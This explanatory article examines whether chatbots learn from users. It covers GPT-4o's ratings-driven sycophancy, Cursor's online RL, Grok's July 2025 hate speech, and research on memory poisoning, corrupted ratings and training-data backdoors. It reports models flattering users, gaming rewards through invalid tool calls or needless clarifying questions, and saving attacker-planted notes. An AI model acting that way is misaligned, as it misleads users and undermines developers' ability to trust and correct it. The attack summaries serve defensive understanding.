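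### Does any company say its weights change during use?

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes training and use as separate steps, with the model using "these learned weights" to write its replies after training. Anthropic's rules also imply that it trains models in batches. If someone withdraws permission, Anthropic stops using their chats in future training, but the chats remain in training runs that have already started and in finished models (Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*).

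The delay between a conversation and its use in a released model can be long. Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if users allow training. According to heise's *Opt-out required*, the company justified this by explaining that models released today began development 18 to 24 months ago. Some messages may reach a released model sooner, because a company can add new conversations late in development. Even so, the process is much slower than in a bot that learns a phrase and repeats it to strangers the same day.

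Meta adds people's interactions with its AI features to its datasets "on a rolling, ongoing basis". The phrase describes data collection, and a company can collect data continuously but train on it only occasionally.

The most ambiguous statement comes from X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which offers xAI's chatbot Grok. X warns that even after users opt out, the model may still be "learning as a result of its normal use" when they use a feature powered by Grok, such as recommendations. Taken literally, this could mean that the model's weights change as people use the site. But X may only mean that its software records what each person clicks on and shows them more of it, which wouldn't require changing Grok's weights. X doesn't say which it means, and the warning concerns features such as recommendations rather than conversations with Grok. xAI's FAQ doesn't settle the question,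 because it doesn't say how often the model is updated.

### How users' ratings made ChatGPT flatter them

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model that most people were using in ChatGPT. The new version soon proved sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, some of whom relied on it for very personal advice.

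OpenAI explained what had happened in two reports, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of ideal responses, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. In the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down.

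Adding a signal from ratings to the main signal can change a model's behavior. In a made-up example, someone asks about a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the ratings signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Share of the total score that comes from ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
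| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

With these numbers, training favors honesty until ratings make up a third of the score, and flattery after that. The main signal still scores the honest reply higher, but it has too little weight to decide the outcome. OpenAI gave a similar explanation, saying the changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

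The ratings were probably not the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI initially thought each change may have contributed. In its first report, the company emphasized that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. People usually rate a reply within seconds of reading it. Someone who is told that their plan is brilliant may click thumbs up at once and discover months later that the advice was bad.

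Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause. The company also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. The people who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to win users' approval would do well on them. Meta had a similar problem when it used the same reward model to select BlenderBot's training data and to grade the results.

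Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though they did not specifically report sycophancy. The company chose the favorable numbers over their impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

None of this required an attacker. Meta's troll filters would have helped little, because they flag people whose labels conflict with everyone else's. These users were probably giving honest ratings, and many liked the same kind of reply. The closest parallel in Meta's work is the experiment in which choosing replies to keep people talking made the bot more controversial. In both cases, the developers rewarded a reaction that was easy to measure and got more of it than they wanted.

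By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives at the start of every conversation. This quickly reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The pause before release had not prevented the failure, because the company hadn't tested for it, but OpenAI had kept fixed versions and so could go back to an earlier model.

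OpenAI then changed how it approves updates. It promised to treat behavior and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when it couldn't measure them precisely and an A/B test looked good. It added tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some updates earlier, and promised to announce even subtle changes. It also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It did not give up training on ratings, which it called "often useful" because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

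### New weights every few hours

Cursor updates its models far more often. Its Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next and shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so the company quickly learns which suggestions people accept.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor turns these choices into a reward. Suppose the company wants to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give the model 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

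0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 points on average, so showing it is better than showing nothing. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15 points on average. The model therefore learns when to make a suggestion as well as what to suggest. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and depends partly on the suggestion's length.

A company can instead leave the model unchanged and train a second one to hide its bad suggestions. GitHub appears to have done this in 2022 with Copilot, a competitor to Cursor, using a small filter that blocked any suggestion scoring below 15%. Cursor wanted its main model to stop producing bad suggestions.

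Cursor's training method works properly only with data from the current version of the model. Each round of training changes the weights, so the responses already collected apply to an older version. Cursor therefore releases the new version, collects fresh responses and trains again. In September 2025, each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted almost the same number of suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and most of the benefit came from showing them fewer suggestions they didn't want.

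In March 2026, Cursor described a similar process for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks on request. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each cycle it:

1. collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version;
2. converts their responses into rewards, and adjusts the weights;
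3. runs the new version through a set of tests, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse;
4. releases it if the results are good.

In A/B tests, Composer's code was 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's project, and users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up message. The gains are modest, but a company that can repeat the process several times a day may accumulate many.

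The methods Cursor calls "online" and "real-time" learning are very fast batch retraining, because everyone uses fixed weights until the next release. Cursor has the shortest published cycle, and it tests each version of Composer before programmers get it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to an open-source system modeled on Cursor's, also recommends an A/B test before a newly trained model replaces the old one.

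Fast training soon exposed faults in Composer's rewards. Composer often has to use tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool request. An invalid request on a difficult task therefore avoided the penalty for failing, and training made such requests more common. Cursor fixed this by counting them as bad examples. Composer also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no points for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but the reward didn't limit them, and the share of responses containing edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

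Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed when a model is trained on real users, because people who need working code will complain. If the reward captures what users want, they write, then a higher reward means a better model. That is true, but in the GPT-4o update the reward failed to capture what users wanted, because they rewarded flattery even though they wanted good advice.

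Accepted code is a narrower signal than a rating in an open conversation, which makes it easier to learn from. Tab suggests code at a particular place in a file, and the programmer either accepts it or doesn't. Programmers can test the code, and they have little reason to keep code that breaks their own project. Someone asking a chatbot about a divorce or a historical event often can't check the answer, and may like it because it is kind or funny, or because it agrees with them. But programmers can still accept bad code, such as code with a security flaw that nobody notices for a year. Composer's signal is also broader than Tab's, because Cursor has to decide which follow-up messages show dissatisfaction.

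### Can research on open conversation catch up?

Meta's researchers have continued BlenderBot's attempt to learn from ordinary conversation. Jason Weston, who had worked on the self-feeding chatbot in 2019, co-wrote *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (September 2025). He and his colleagues started with WildChat, a collection of more than a million public conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of users' messages repeated or refined an earlier request in a way that gave the model some feedback, while just over 1% expressed praise or satisfaction. The messages in the first group gave the model far more information than a click would, though some only added a detail and weren't complaints.

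The researchers tried two methods on a small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. In the first, they trained the model to prefer replies it had rewritten using users' feedback. In the second, a language model summarized each person's preferences from their past conversations. The small model then wrote 64 replies to a request, and a reward model scored them using that summary. The researchers trained the small model to prefer the highest-scoring reply to the lowest.

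Another language model, OpenAI's o3, compared the results with ChatGPT's original replies and judged which ones each user would prefer.

| Training | Wins against ChatGPT's original replies |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewritten replies, without the user's feedback | 46.3% |
| Rewritten replies, with the user's feedback | 52.0% |
| Reward model, without the user's history | 47.9% |
| Reward model, with the user's history | 51.3% |

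Both methods worked, but much of the improvement did not depend on their new features. Rewriting replies without any feedback gave about 70% of the gain from rewriting them with it, and a reward model with no information about the user gave about 80% of the gain from one that had it. Users still contributed in every case, because all of these methods trained on their requests. In a separate test, ten people preferred both trained models to the original about 73% of the time, but that test did not include the versions without feedback or user information.

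Training on conversations from 1,268 people also worked better than training on a similar amount of data from only ten.

To avoid training on ChatGPT's writing, the Meta researchers kept the users' messages but had Llama write new replies in place of ChatGPT's. Unlike in a public product, a user's complaint might therefore follow a reply that the user had never seen. Cursor avoids this mismatch by releasing each version and collecting users' responses to it. The Meta researchers expected major gains from doing the same with a chatbot, but they did not try it.

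They also simulated users who pointed out mistakes in the model's solutions to math problems. Training on these conversations raised its average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users never supplied the right answer, but unlike many real users, they knew where the mistake was, because human experts had already marked it.

Other researchers train entirely on simulated users. *UserRL* (2025) provides eight environments in which a model practices with users simulated by another language model. The trained models also worked well with different simulated users and, in some tests, with real people. Simulation lets a developer make mistakes in private and keeps trolls out of the data. But Jackson and colleagues point out that people are much harder to simulate than the computers they use.

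### Improving without new weights

A chatbot can also become more useful to someone, and may seem to them to be learning, while its weights stay the same. ChatGPT's memory and training settings are separate, so a person can tell OpenAI not to train on their chats and still have ChatGPT remember that they are vegetarian. Google lets eligible Gemini users read, correct and delete a summary of what the bot has stored about them. Grok can search public posts on X while writing a reply, so it can discuss something that happened a minute ago.

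Where a correction is made can affect whether an assistant keeps it. Smith (2026), in *Interview with Minji Park*, describes a test with 44 cases in which a user told an assistant something and later changed it. At first, removing the outdated line from the context worked as well as removing it from the assistant's stored memory. But on the next turn, the software put the line back into the context in 31 of the 44 cases. It never came back when the researchers removed it from memory. Park acknowledges that the team has not yet tested the system with live users.

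Memory and tools are also the main options for companies that don't control the model they use. Cursor could retrain Composer 2.5 because it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download (*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*). A company that rents access to another developer's closed model usually can't retrain it in the same way, but it can save notes, add tools and rewrite the model's instructions.

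A chatbot that stores memories of a user can still learn bad behavior from them, though this normally affects only that user. OpenAI found that in some cases memory made ChatGPT's sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

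## Can hostile users still corrupt a deployed chatbot?

Hostile users can still get a chatbot to post abuse by putting the right text into its context, and they may be able to do longer-lasting damage through its stored memory or training data. Fixed weights stop them from changing the model for everyone within hours. But in July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public even though, by xAI's account, its weights had not changed.

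| Where the hostile text ends up | Who it can affect | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The person in that conversation, and anyone else who can see the replies | Until the conversation ends or the software stops supplying the text | Delete the text or change the bot's instructions |
| Stored memory | One user, or everyone who shares the memory | Until someone deletes the entry | Find and delete the entry, along with any copies |
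| Ratings used for training | Everyone who uses the retrained model | Until the company replaces that version | Restore an earlier version, discard the ratings and retrain |
| Documents used for training | Everyone, though perhaps only when a message contains a certain phrase | Until the company replaces that version, or longer if the next one trains on the same documents | The same, but the documents are harder to find |

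### Grok in July 2025

Grok replies publicly when people mention it in a post on X, formerly Twitter. On 8 July 2025, it began calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes how it mocked a Jewish surname and named Hitler when a user asked which historical figure could best deal with Jewish people. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust.

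Grok could also give more help with a hostile request than Tay could. Saeedy (2025) reports in *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* that Grok gave users advice on breaking into the home of a lawyer who had run for office in Minnesota, and on assaulting him.

xAI published an explanation on 12 July, which the website *groks instructies* reproduces. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a software update had accidentally added a set of old instructions to Grok's context. They described the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. These lines made Grok follow the lead of earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused. xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m. the next day, 16 hours after the update.

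The public's posts influenced Grok through its context. When someone wrote an anti-Semitic post and mentioned the bot, the software gave the model that thread and an instruction to match the thread's tone, which the model did. A person who started a different thread used the same model, with the same weights, but without those posts in its context.

Outsiders can't fully check this account. NPR linked the outburst to another instruction, added the weekend before, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. xAI removed that instruction on Tuesday too. Willison, a software developer and blogger, noticed that the line about offending people was missing from the prompts xAI had previously published, as one would expect if it came from forgotten code. Some of the other old instructions do match a prompt xAI published in May. Under both explanations,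 Grok's instructions caused the outburst. xAI also said that the update was independent of the language model and that its other services using Grok models were unaffected.

The first statements, however, could have led anyone who read only them to conclude that Grok had learned its views from the public. PolitiFact quotes Grok itself blaming "an earlier model iteration", and Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes xAI on how X's users helped it "update the model".

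A chatbot's explanation of its own faults is poor evidence, because it can write a plausible cause without having seen the company's logs. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports one such explanation from August 2026, when Grok blamed a "prompt-injection glitch" for its false accusations against Elon Musk. Prompt injection means slipping instructions into text that a model reads.

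| | Tay, March 2016 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | An echo command for the dictated posts; unknown for the others | Instructions to match a thread's tone and not to fear giving offense |
| Where users' words went | The context, and possibly a reply bank or the weights | The context |
| Duration | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| Remedy | Microsoft withdrew the bot and never relaunched it | xAI deleted the instructions, tested the bot again and restored it after four days |

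xAI's remedy was much easier than repairing a model. It tried variations of the instructions to find the harmful lines, deleted the added set, and then ran simulations of the threads that had gone wrong. Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, reports that the account was replying to people again on Saturday, 12 July.

Grok's old posts soon caused trouble again. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, xAI explained that when someone asked its new model, Grok 4, for its surname, the model searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Grok's earlier output had entered the new model's context through a web search, without any training. xAI fixed this by changing the prompts.

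The main defense against hostile text in a chatbot's context is to check replies before sending them. On 8 July xAI said it had begun to block hate speech before Grok posted it, which it could have done earlier. Companies also need to test new instructions as carefully as new weights. xAI described a thorough process for testing both its models and the public bot, but the code change that introduced the old instructions evidently got past that process.

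### False entries in stored memory

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who plant false notes in the memory of a victim's assistant without talking to it. The attacker hides text in a document or web page. When the victim asks the assistant to read it, the assistant may save a false note, for instance that the victim prefers a certain brand of drink. The note can affect later conversations in which the document no longer appears.

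The researchers tested six models on 700 pairs of a document and a false note. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the notes about preferences, beliefs and behavior, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2%. Of the notes meant to change how the assistant used tools or handled files, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%.

A saved note mattered mostly when the victim later raised a related subject. The software then retrieved the note at least 90% of the time, compared with 3% to 18% for unrelated subjects. Once retrieved, the note influenced 42% to 89% of related conversations, depending on the model and the type of note. Attacks using notes about preferences and behavior succeeded from start to finish in 41% to 74% of related conversations.

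Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on live products. Both ChatGPT and Claude saved the false note in 24 cases. But the researchers had picked attacks that worked in their earlier tests, so the result shows that live products are vulnerable but not how often a typical attack would succeed.

Each note affects only one person's assistant. The attacker can still reach many people, because anyone may ask an assistant to read the same web page.

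Instructing models not to save notes from outside documents protected some of them well. The best version of this instruction cut the attacks' success rate to zero for Claude and Gemini. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, it cut the rate from 95% to 6%, but attackers who adapted to the instruction raised it to 65%. Users can also delete a false note if they notice it.

Attackers can do more damage when several users share one memory. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents for shopping, medical records and general questions. Each agent saved past requests from all its users, along with its reasoning, and retrieved similar ones as examples for new requests. An attacker with only an ordinary user's access got misleading records into the memory 98.2% of the time on average, and the agents followed them 76.8% of the time.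 In the medical case, a question about one patient's prescription could bring up another patient's.

The obvious defense is never to put one user's memories into another user's context. Dong and colleagues consider shared memory common, but they mistakenly cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example. That setting controls training and does not put one person's saved memories into someone else's chat. Their results therefore apply better to an agent that a hospital's staff share than to a consumer chatbot. Keeping users' memories separate fails if the attacker takes over the victim's account.

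### Can software recognize a false memory?

Filters that look for hidden instructions or abuse can miss plain false statements, which contain neither. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added false statements to the stored conversations in a standard memory test. One stated that a user had 15 Spotify playlists instead of 20. The false statements made up only 1.2% of the memory, but they cut the assistant's accuracy from 85% to 30%. A filter that caught 83% of hidden instructions in another test rejected none of the 360 false statements. BlenderBot 3's filters similarly failed to stop the bot from claiming that Trump was still president.

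Another defense is to label each memory with its source, such as the user or a web page, and give preference to trusted sources during retrieval. Karunanidhi's system did this by combining a score for the memory's similarity to the question with a score for how trusted its source was.

With the original settings, a trusted memory could outrank an untrusted one only if the untrusted one's similarity score was less than 0.175 higher. The false statements gained 0.32 in similarity because their wording resembled the questions, so the defense made no measurable difference.

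Karunanidhi then raised the penalty for an untrusted source to 0.245 points. Since a perfect match earned only 0.45 points for similarity, an untrusted memory's similarity score now had to be about 0.54 (0.245 ÷ 0.45) higher than a trusted memory's to outrank it. Accuracy rose from 32% to 70% when most of the untrusted memories were harmless. But when the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the system retrieved none of them and accuracy fell to 4%. An assistant that reads web pages for its user would often be in that position. Karunanidhi suggests giving untrusted memories a limited number of places among the results instead of lowering their scores, but has not built this.

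A source label also has to be hard to fake. If an assistant summarizes a hostile web page and saves the summary, the software may record it as the assistant's own work. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes a system that permanently records each memory's origin when the memory is written. In tests of four published attacks on eight models, none of 1,152 attempts succeeded, compared with 38.2% without the defense. The agents did equally well on ordinary tasks with and without it. By design, the system blocks only consequential actions. It might stop an assistant from sending files to a stranger, but not from recommending a brand because of a false note. Defenses for this specific problem are still rare, according to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026).

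### Corrupted ratings

Corrupted ratings can affect every user once a chatbot is retrained on them. Hillel and colleagues simulated an attacker who could write prompts and rate replies but could not write the replies. The attacker got a model to produce a false statement some of the time and gave those replies a thumbs up. The researchers then trained a model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 examples, 200 of which came from the attacker.

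Before this training, the model chose the false answer to multiple-choice questions about made-up creatures 5% of the time. Afterwards it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Adding ordinary feedback did little to weaken the attack, since 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still produced a rate of 73%.

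The multiple-choice results probably exaggerate the danger to a chatbot, because people seldom ask one to choose between two prepared answers. When the researchers asked open questions about the same subjects, the model went back to its original answers, even after training on 5,000 examples, 40% of them hostile. When half of 10,000 examples were hostile, it gave false answers 16% of the time.

Insecure code was an exception. After only 200 hostile examples, the model included a particular security flaw in 60% of its solutions to open programming tasks. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model favor something it can already do than to make it contradict what it has learned. The result is a concern for companies such as Cursor that train coding models on users' reactions.

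The attack was also much weaker with another common training method, where the multiple-choice figure was only 11%, although the paper calls the effects comparable. The researchers did not test the private safeguards that commercial companies may use.

If each account could give only three ratings, this attacker would need 67 accounts to supply 200 ratings. A company could also look for accounts that keep praising the same false claim, much as Meta's filters judged users by their other messages. If a bad version still reached the public, the company could restore the previous one, which took OpenAI about a day in April 2025.

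To retrain without the hostile ratings, the company would also need a record of which ratings came from the same account. Privacy measures such as Anthropic's separation of chats from user IDs can make this record harder to keep. The company could instead give each account a random code, which would let it find and remove all of an account's ratings without knowing whose they were.

### Small numbers of poisoned documents

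An attacker may need surprisingly few documents to plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that a certain phrase triggers, in a model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model write gibberish whenever it read the trigger phrase.

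The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but it did not work with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text.

Clean text probably did so little to dilute the attack because it never contained the phrase, so it gave the model no examples of a normal response to it. Cinà and colleagues distinguish such backdoors from "indiscriminate" attacks, which make a system worse in general. Making a chatbot rude to everyone would be an indiscriminate attack, and the many polite replies in ordinary conversations would work against training it to be rude in general. The result therefore does not mean that 250 hostile messages could turn a chatbot into what people believe Tay became.

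Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning is closer to how a company might train on conversations. The phrase made a model answer harmful questions it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of hostile examples, even when the researchers increased the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the phrase, the models behaved normally, so ordinary testing could easily miss the fault.

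It is unclear how well this would work against a commercial chatbot. Even the largest of these models had less than a tenth as many weights as BlenderBot 3, and the backdoors produced simple behavior. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into a chatbot. In a separate experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

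A company can filter documents before training, limit how many it takes from one source, and search the finished model for backdoors. It also needs records of where each document came from, so that it can remove everything from a hostile source and retrain. Restoring an earlier version is less reliable than it is for ratings, because a backdoor may go unnoticed for months, and by then the earlier versions may contain it too.

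### Would fixed weights have saved Tay?

Tay's offensive posts may have come from a model that changed as conversations came in, but this is the only possible cause that fixed weights would have ruled out. Users could still have made Tay repeat their words with the echo command, and Tay could still have reused stored messages. It would also have kept anything offensive it had picked up from its original data.

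Fixed weights prevent conversations with users from causing lasting changes in a chatbot, but they don't prevent the bot from writing harmful replies during those conversations. A bot can repeat Tay's public disgrace if it posts publicly, follows the lead of whoever is talking to it, and has no effective check on its replies. Grok met all three conditions in July 2025.
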